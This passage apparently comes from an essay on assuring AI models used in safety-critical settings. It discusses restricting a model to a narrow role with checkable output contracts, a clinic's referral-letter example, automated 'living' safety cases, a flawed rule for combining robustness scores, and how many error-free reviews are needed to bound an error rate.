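One response is to give the model a defined job instead of trying to assure it for everything. Zheng and colleagues propose this for vehicles, drones and robots. In their design, a language or vision model turns sensor data into an explicit description of objects, positions and rules. Other software can check this description and use it for planning, and the model never controls the machine directly.

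Engineers also write a contract for each connection between the model and the rest of the system, setting out the conditions under which the model should work and the properties its output should have. For example, a report of a pedestrian should come with the evidence for it, the place and time it applies to, and an estimate of its uncertainty. If the conditions do not hold, the output should be "unknown". The model may help draft these contracts, but Zheng and colleagues want engineers to check the drafts independently.

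A clinic could do the same by using its language model only to draft referral letters from patients' records. The role is then clear, and so are many of the hazards, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy. An ordinary program can compare the drugs, doses and allergies in the letter with the record. It wouldn't detect that the letter describes a worrying cough as mild, so the clinic would still need an error rate from tests on real letters, and a GP who reads each one. Like other reviewers, the GP may miss errors, but the clinic can measure how often.

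With this restriction, the clinic gives up most of what makes a general-purpose model attractive. The clinic also has to enforce it, because if the GP can type a question about drug interactions into the same window, the evidence about letters does not cover the answer.

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao argues that a certification that takes years is of little use for a model with a new version every week. Zhao therefore proposes a "living" safety case that software assembles automatically. Each test result is stored with the property tested, the test conditions and a digital fingerprint of the exact file tested. Fixed rules determine the properties of the whole system from those of its parts, and a program blocks the release if the result violates the safety policy.

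Automation of this kind makes it harder to release a new version based on tests of an old one. But the safety case still depends on sound rules for combining evidence. In one of Zhao's examples, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on the answer, and a rule described as conservative gives the pair a score of 0.6. If each score is the share of attacked inputs that the model gets right, both models may be right on only 40% of those inputs. When they disagree, a vote between the two cannot settle which is right, so 0.6 is not a safe lower limit.

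Another example is a system that answers questions from a collection of documents. Zhao bases the claim that it is "truthful" on the accuracy of the documents and on how often the search finds the right ones. Neither shows whether the model reports the documents correctly, and Chen and colleagues point out that language models can make things up even when they have the right reference text.

The evidence in these examples comes from tests during development. Evidence from use would show how the model handles the questions people actually ask, and Zheng and colleagues also want engineers to revise their contracts as this evidence comes in. But someone has to find out which answers were wrong, and users report only the errors they notice.

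Frequent new versions make it hard to gather enough of this evidence. Suppose reviewers check 500 referral letters a week and find no errors. If the letters are independent, the reviewers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.6%. When a new version arrives the following week, they have to start again unless the developers can show that the old results still apply. If the clinic kept the same version for six months, 13,000 letters without an error would lower the limit to about 0.023%. The reviewers can count errors because the clinic has decided what a referral letter must get right. For a model that answers any question, they would have to decide that again for each new kind of request.
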